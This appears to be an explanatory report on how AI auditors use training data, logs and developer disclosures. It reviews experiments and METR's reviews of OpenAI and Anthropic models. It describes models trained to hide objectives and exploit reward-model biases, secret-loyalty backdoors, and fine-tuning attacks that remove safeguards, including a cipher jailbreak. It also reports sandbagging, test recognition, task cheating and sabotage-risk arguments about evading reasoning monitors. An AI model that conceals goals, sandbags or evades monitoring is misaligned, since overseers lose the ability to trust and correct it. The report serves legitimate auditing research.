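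In *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google writes that source code may give little insight into how a system works or why it made a decision, and that releasing it could expose intellectual property and help people abuse the system. Google also warns against requiring disclosure of training data, which could breach copyright, privacy or client contracts. For checks before release, it recommends that independent professionals audit a company's governance processes. Such an audit would rely on contextual information, so Google was not asking for black-box tests alone.

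Google has a point about code. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and nobody could predict its answers by reading the program that trained it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise notes that code audits might not suit AI products well, partly because the auditor would also need training data. But this is a reason to give auditors more than the code. Google also treats testing and code access as alternatives, while Casper and colleagues want the code mainly so that auditors can run better tests. And Google's claim is only about performance. An input/output test may well be the best way to measure a model's accuracy, but it won't show whether the developer trained the model on stolen books.

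Like Google, the Polish employers' association ZPP objected to the draft law's source code requirement. Its *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called the requirement disproportionate as worded. The dispute has continued since the AI Act became law. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asked for the Act's provisions on source code to be removed. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on rules that could give it access to source code and weights when it evaluates general-purpose models. CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) called that access "clearly disproportionate".

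### A thousand prompts without a failure

Records can change what a test result means. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a customer service model gives dangerous advice, sends it 1,000 typical customer requests, and finds no dangerous answers.

The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, its chance of getting through 1,000 independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and lower for any higher p, so the evaluator can report 0.3% as a 95% upper bound. Bounds calculated this way will be too low at most one time in twenty. For n requests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

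The evaluator then sees the developer's training records, which show that 400 of the 1,000 requests were in the training data along with good answers. The model may have memorised those answers, so the evaluator excludes those 400 requests. The other 600 give a bound of 3/600, or 0.5%.

The deployment logs show that in 2% of real use, the model works through a tool that looks up and changes customers' orders. The test never covered this tool, so the evaluator has no evidence about that 2% and must allow that the model could fail every time. The overall upper bound on the failure rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.5%.

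| What the evaluator knows | Calculation | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The test results | 3/1,000 | 0.3% |
| Also that 400 requests were in the training data | 3/600 | 0.5% |
| Also that 2% of use runs through an untested tool | 0.98 × 0.5% + 2% | About 2.5% |

The bound is now about eight times as high, though the model is exactly the same and may never fail at all. The records only showed that the evidence was weaker than it looked. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

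- The 600 remaining requests are an independent, random sample of use without the tool. If the developer had trained on all the common requests, the 600 would be mostly unusual ones, and the bound would apply only to requests like those.
- The evaluator recognises every failure. If a fifth of dangerous answers slipped past, the 0.5% would become about 0.6%.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as it does with customers, and the developer hasn't changed it since.
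- The training records and logs are complete, and the tool's share of use stays at 2%.

The logs also show what to test next. Suppose the evaluator sends 300 more requests and none fails. If they are ordinary requests, the overall bound drops to about 2.3%. If they go through the tool, it drops to about 0.6%, even with a stricter calculation that keeps the combined confidence at 95%. The requests through the tool are still black-box queries, but the evaluator would not have known to make them without the logs.

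Supporters of black-box audits could fairly reply that the evaluator, who could test at will, should have written new requests and kept them private. This would have avoided the contamination without needing any records. But new requests to the ordinary chat service would not have revealed the tool.

Suppose also that a regulator requires a failure rate below 1%. If it presumes compliance, the model passes whatever the records show, because the evaluator has found no failures. If it presumes non-compliance, the model passes on the test results alone but not once the evaluator has seen the logs, so the developer has a good reason to withhold them. Cen and Alur are right that a presumption of non-compliance encourages companies to hand over evidence, but only favourable evidence. To get unfavourable evidence as well, the regulator could require a full account of how customers use the model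 and count any undocumented use as untested.

### The three approaches side by side

Authors define these approaches differently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the same three-way division as Casper and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, counts training data as white-box evidence and deployment logs as grey-box evidence. Readers told that an auditor had "white-box access" should therefore check what the auditor saw.

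Auditors also differ in what they can see, and none sees everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

The table below uses the division by Casper and colleagues. Its last row covers trust, which every approach requires to some degree. Contextual information requires the most trust when it is the developer's own summary and much less when it is raw material the auditor can search, as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

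| | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | How does this system respond to these inputs? How often does it fail on a given kind of request? | Can further training bring back a harmful ability? Does the model carry information it shouldn't use? Which unusual inputs make it fail? | What did the developer train on, test and leave out? Where did a flaw come from? Did the developer know about it? |
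| Typical blind spots | Rare triggers, memorised test answers, parts of the product the test didn't reach, the developer's reasons | Filters and tools around the model, how people use it, where the data came from, mechanisms that current methods can't interpret | Flaws nobody recorded, how the finished model actually behaves, the effect of a given training choice |
| Dependence on the developer's honesty | Low for the answers themselves. The auditor still has to trust that the tested system is the one in use and that the developer hasn't prepared it for the test. | Low for what the auditor measures. The auditor still has to trust that these are the weights in use. | High, since the developer writes and selects most of the records. Raw data, and tests that could contradict the records, reduce it. |

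## Experiments on what training data and development records reveal (2025–2026)

Both 2024 papers argued mostly from principle and past cases. In March 2025, researchers began to measure what auditors gain from seeing training data and other records. In most of these experiments, one group hides a flaw in a model, and auditors with different tools or information look for it.

### The hidden-objective game

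In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A red team had trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four other teams then tried to identify the objective.

To train an assistant, developers have people rate a sample of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models have biases, so an answer can score well even though people wouldn't prefer it. The red team trained its model to exploit such biases, a behavior that Marks and colleagues called reward model sycophancy.

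Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They followed the same three stages:

1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The biases included a taste for needless decimal places and for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. The model learned to exploit most of these biases in its answers. The researchers held back five, which the model had only read about.
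3. The model learned not to reveal any of this when questioned. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, so concealment was part of the objective.

The rebuilt model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had held back. This suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

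*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original game, the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The techniques included questioning the model, searching its training data and studying its activations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data".

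The data also helped researchers study the model's internals. The original game used a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an ordinary one and still found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. They did not run a game, so they couldn't say whether that feature would have led a team to the answer.

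Querying the model could also reveal information about its biases, but only with unusual prompts. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples contained such information. When they asked it to continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model once it had learned to conceal its biases.

### What the game could not separate

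The game's design can't show that the training data decided the outcome, because the winning teams also had the weights and no team had only one of the two. The one team with neither may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that described the biases in plain words, so a team could find the flaw by reading about it. A developer who accidentally trains a flaw into a model doesn't leave a description of it in the training data. And because the model had a hidden objective, the game couldn't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

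Running more games with human auditors would not easily fix this, because nobody can replay a game after learning its answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose, also had only one team and could not estimate detection rates.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. This is better evidence that the data matters than the human game gives, because agents can start afresh each time, which let the researchers repeat the audit many times. But the researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it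 may do worse on others.

*AuditBench* suggests that the weights may have contributed less to the three teams' success than the training data did. It compared 13 sets of tools, none of which included training data, on 56 models with implanted flaws. The best tools needed only queries and raised an agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. However, *AuditBench* used different models from the three teams, and its auditor was an AI agent.

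### Giving auditors different information

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) separated the data from the model in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which customers can use to remove the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that checks fine-tuning jobs before anyone uses the new model. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times.

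The agent gave every job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that false alarms on the harmless jobs stayed within a chosen limit. The table gives the share of attack audits that raised an alarm.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
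| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, queries and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of the previous row, plus summaries of the data and a Python interpreter | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data was far more useful than queries at every limit, especially when the agent could turn what it read into a test. In one attack, the customer's examples teach the model a cipher, and it then answers harmful questions written in that cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few examples and used it to put a harmful question to both versions of the model. The original version gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful reply. Without the data, the agent would have had no reason to try that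 cipher. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that contextual information helps auditors design better tests.

Detection also depended on how much of the data the agent read. In another attack, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and an agent that looked at a few lines usually missed them. It caught the attack when it also had a summary of the whole dataset.

The figures for the larger sets of tools are uncertain. Each row is based on 100 audits of harmless jobs, so the 1% column allows only one false alarm. Allowing none lowers the figure in the last row from 56.2% to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues also chose attacks that evade existing defences, so plain queries may work better against cruder attacks.

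In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied what the auditor knew. They trained models to encourage users with certain extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The main models encouraged such action in about 70% of the conversations that met these conditions. The researchers then tried five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties.

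Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which kind of user set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique. Each rate is based on only 30 responses, so the differences between techniques mean little.

An auditor would rarely know the name in advance, but it appeared in the training conversations. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of these conversations for signs of trouble. It picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though at that level a larger share of the conversations it flagged were harmless. The planted examples openly encouraged harmful acts, so they were easier to recognise than a subtler attack would be.

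Deployment records can make a test look more like real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri, an automated auditing tool, the code, tool definitions and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) from real deployments. Petri's average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on a measure of how hard its conversations are to tell from real ones. The added realism did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks.

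The value of ordinary documentation is less clear. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far more queries or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. They wrote that the same procedure could cover documentation and logs, but did not test either.

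### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

An auditor who has the training data of a large model still can't read it all. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer. For one of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents with about 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

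1. **Find matches.** The program finds every passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. A passage can't run on past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the program drops any passage that is part of a longer match.
2. **Keep the unusual ones.** For each passage, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens. The result is low when the passage is long or contains rare words. The program keeps the passages with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
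3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping passages and combines extracts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents by how many words they share with the user's prompt and the answer, giving rarer words more weight.

Ai2 makes the first step fast enough by preparing an index of the training data in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Without it, the program would have to search trillions of tokens for each possible passage in an answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's speed test, contains about 105,000 such passages.

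For each starting point in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that point onward would fall in the sorted index. The longest match must begin at one of the two entries next to that position, so one lookup is enough. Each lookup takes about 40 steps because every step halves the part of the index left to search. In the speed test, the first three stages of the process took 4.46 seconds on average.

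The search needs the complete training data, because a failure to find a match would mean little if some of the data were missing from the index. Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can check the results. A company that keeps its data private could run the same search for an auditor, but the auditor would have to trust that the index was complete.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, and the document shows where it came from. This can help a developer fix a fault. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes how one of Ai2's models gave a false knowledge cutoff of August 2023. Ai2 traced the error to the model's post-training data and used this finding to improve a larger model.

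A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from other documents that put it differently, or it might have produced a common phrase without seeing that document. Liu, who led the research, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". The direct test would be to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed. Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect, but Liu and colleagues think this would take too much computation for trillions of tokens. An AI judge also rated only 63.3% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

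The lack of a match does not prove that a model's output is original, because the model may have reworded what it learned. In computer code, for example, renaming the variables does not change what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that this breaks a long match into short fragments. After such renaming, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

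### Subliminal learning

OLMoTrace depends on a visible resemblance between an answer and its training text. In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, described a case with no such resemblance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, to love owls. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that refers to owls. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student shows the same preference for owls.

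According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 examples, after a format filter had removed 23–38% of the teacher's number data. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on a small open-weight model with several animals. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when training and testing both used the model's default system prompt. The share reached 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The experiment found no effect with dolphins.

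Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Vo and colleagues report that in Cloud's experiments the two needed to share a base model or have base models that behaved alike. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also says the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model.

Blank and colleagues propose that the owl prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers would develop a similar shift, and with it the preference for owls. In a different model, the same direction would have a different meaning. To test this, the researchers measured whether such a shift helped a model predict a teacher's output. It helped most reliably when the output came from the same model.

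This requirement isn't absolute. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models of different designs.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. With an empty prompt, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA.

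But Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model, so Nief and colleagues worked on open-weight models. OpenAI's own records would show whether its service uses LoRA.

### Where the data came from

Someone who read all 10,000 training examples would see only numbers. A filter for harmful content would pass them, and a search for text about owls would find none. Egler and colleagues included a harmful version, in which the numbers came from a misaligned teacher, among their eight attacks. Their agent detected it less often than any other attack. When the agent did flag it, this was often because the training prompts repeatedly asked for "just the numbers", which looked like part of a jailbreak.

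One line in a log recording the data's origin would help an auditor much more than the whole dataset. If the log line gave the model that wrote the numbers, what that model started from and its system prompt, the auditor would know that the student model might have a preference for owls and could test for it.

The record may need to go back many generations of models. Vo and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, and then trained each new student on the previous student's numbers, for ten generations. Only the first teacher was trained on text about owls. Owls appeared in 55.6% of the first student's answers and 21.1% of the tenth's, but in none of 300 answers from the original model. A record that named only the previous model in the chain would not have revealed where the preference came from. The rates come from three chains, and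 the researchers had chosen two of the three teachers partly because most of their output passed the filter. The preference might fade faster in other chains.

An auditor who has the full record can still run the wrong test. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, though their activations still showed the shift. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss the effect. If nobody has noticed a trait in the teacher, the auditor can learn from the record only which model to examine.

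The data is still partly readable. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its output by searching for a prompt that would explain it. The paper itself identifies traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without using the training data. Both methods take more work than reading a log entry, but an auditor can use them when the developer kept no log or won't share it.

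## Reviews built on internal documents and written answers (2025 to spring 2026)

In the experiments with planted flaws, the researchers decided what each auditor could see, but an outside evaluator of a commercial model has to ask the developer for information. In August 2025, METR began asking developers a standard list of written questions. Over the next nine months, it also published reviews based on confidential material from OpenAI and Anthropic.

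### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating whether GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons in writing before it answers, could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. It mainly measured the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports METR's estimate as about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for the earlier model o3. METR concluded that this was far below what the model would need to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to keep itself running outside anyone's control.

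That conclusion would be wrong if the model was sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose. METR used another AI model to check the written reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, its staff found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. The lack of evidence in the reasoning is also much less reassuring if the developer trained the model to keep such signs out of it. METR could not find out whether OpenAI had done this by running more tests of the same kind, so it asked OpenAI, using a list of questions it called an assurance checklist.

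The system card summarises three of METR's assumptions and OpenAI's answers. The last column below gives the reason each one matters.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A low score may reflect concealment, and clean reasoning proves little |
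| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | METR's results fit the growth in effective training compute, and OpenAI has no particular reason to think the reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Experience with earlier models is a poor guide |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers have seen | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance | METR may have measured the model well below its best |

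Effective compute is an estimate of how much computing power a developer would have needed to match a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It therefore increases with better methods as well as more hardware.

METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations, and repeated the point in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The public could not check this, because METR's report on GPT-5 left out the details. Lucas Sato of METR listed the checklist's specific wording among the redactions.

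METR published a full checklist two months later, in a review of a report by Anthropic. It had asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions or say that it couldn't, with a short explanation each time. They include these:

- Anthropic did not train or modify the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability METR was concerned about.
- The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next, which might let it plan without writing anything down.
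- Anthropic did not directly train the chain of thought to please human readers, or penalise the model for writing about deception or scheming.
- The model never played dumb at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have detected it.
- The model has no abilities that depend on tools or settings METR didn't get.
- Researchers know of nothing else that they would consider essential to an upper estimate of the model's dangerous abilities.

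A confirmed item is still only the developer's word, but it is more useful than a general statement that the model is safe, because it is about a fact that somebody at the company has to check. The word "known" weakens several items, since a company that never looked for evidence against METR's results can truthfully say that it knows of none. The item about playing dumb is better because the developer also has to confirm that it looked.

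METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It added an assumption that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety work or security inside OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. By June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was updating its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

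### Reviewing the attack on gpt-oss

METR also reviewed an experiment that OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It tried to remove the model's safeguards by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology data or hacking challenges.

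METR (2025) worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, transcripts from an older model that had been through the same treatment, and a meeting with the researchers. OpenAI wanted only recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

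METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so its score seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust and to train the attack model on similar material. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added training examples in which o3 had planted errors in biology protocols.

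OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one urgent item only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had run the experiment, but could not tell what result would have counted as a failure.

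The gpt-oss model card covers all the reviewers, who also included the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. In it, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations, says it acted on 11, and explains why it rejected three urgent ones. One of the three was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would have left a major gap.

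OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked for one material change to METR's discussion of the missing criteria, which was to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers can't see what the differences were.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

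METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated October 28, went further into a company's internal evidence. Anthropic (2025) had written the underlying report as practice for more capable models, and had asked both METR and an internal team to review it. It argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage. The report covers nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting weaknesses in code. Its case rested on three claims about Opus 4:

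1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Much of the evidence was public. METR also received existing nonpublic documents, including the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also received written answers to the checklist and to follow-up questions, and spoke to staff.

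In follow-up questions, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and what it knew about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early checkpoints. METR also asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute between models. Anthropic provided more detail, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. The other questions were about whistleblowing and training pressure on the chain of thought.

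The question about training pressure led Anthropic to revise several passages of the report. Anthropic had first indicated on the checklist that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR probably could not have found this by testing the finished model, and Anthropic had apparently not noticed it before METR asked.

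METR rated each major claim on the quality of the reasoning, on whether the information was adequate, and on how far METR agreed. For the first two it used a three-step scale. "Sufficient" meant minor issues at most, "non-critical" meant at least one significant issue that did not affect the main conclusion, and "critical" meant an issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. It didn't rate anything critical. These are some of the ratings:

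| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
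| The risk that it poisons future training data is small | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

The separate columns let METR accept a conclusion while objecting to the argument for it, which it did more and more in later reviews.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic rewrote parts of its report in response and settled other points in conversation. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop understates how much changed.

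### Judging what the public can't read

Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the difference. METR used four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of text Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
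- Materiality: whether any removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR thought both reasons were fair. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

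Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It covered the figures behind one part of the case for Opus 4, that the model was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model with a longer record. METR recommended a public summary. Anthropic added a statement that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute with METR, but did not publish the estimate. Readers know what kind of evidence METR relied on, but have to trust METR about what it showed.

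### METR's main disagreement

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about what a model can do without written reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 needs its written reasoning for complex work, so a monitor that reads the reasoning should notice a plot. METR mostly accepted this for complex tasks, but thought that recognising a test or keeping quiet about a goal might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought that training could teach it, especially if the model had been under pressure to keep such thoughts out of its chain of thought. The corrected checklist answer showed that there had been some such pressure. If Opus 4 could recognise tests this way, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence.

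Anthropic had also cited the hidden-objective game by Marks and colleagues as evidence that its auditors could catch a misaligned model. METR replied that it was unsurprising for auditors, especially ones with the training data, to catch behaviour so broad and easy to trigger. It considered the result weak evidence about subtler or rarer kinds of misalignment.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1 was low. It thought instinctual misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. Anthropic largely agreed with both the internal review and METR's, though the team behind the report did not endorse every concern.

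### Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed the February 11 version and a March 3 revision. Both reviews are titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR again saw the full report, including its five redacted passages, and a draft of the internal review. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. This time it describes no checklist or staff interviews.

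Many of the answers never became public. METR labelled some of its objections "resolved by private correspondence" and downgraded others. For example, it had originally raised a significant issue about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan the tasks for this. It reported privately to METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had looked at those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue to minor. The label is useful because readers can see from it that METR was persuaded by something other than the published argument.

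Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. Anthropic said the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

METR had two major disagreements with the report. It thought Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour might not be sensitive enough, since the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. METR's own testing added to this doubt by finding 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had used different checks for the two models. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, whereas it had mostly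 agreed with the closest claims about Opus 4.

METR also saw very little evidence that put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, reporting that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

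METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The revisions again removed objections, this time two significant issues and six minor ones. METR had "mostly agreed" with the February version's claim that Anthropic's training practices were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but had found a significant issue in the reasoning. It agreed with the claim in the March version and rated the reasoning sufficient. METR (2026) recommends that readers rely on the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. A developer may improve its argument by responding to objections, but readers also need to know how good the argument was before outside review.

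METR had less control over publication than before, at least on paper. In October, it had an informal understanding with Anthropic that the company would check the review only for confidential information, but in March Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and it would have been awkward to cancel the review silently because METR was free to tell the public that one was under way. The only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR said it wanted to move away from general veto rights.

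### The staff survey in May 2026

METR saw more details of the survey for its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on May 8. Anthropic argued in that section that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6. METR received the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations, along with some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research.

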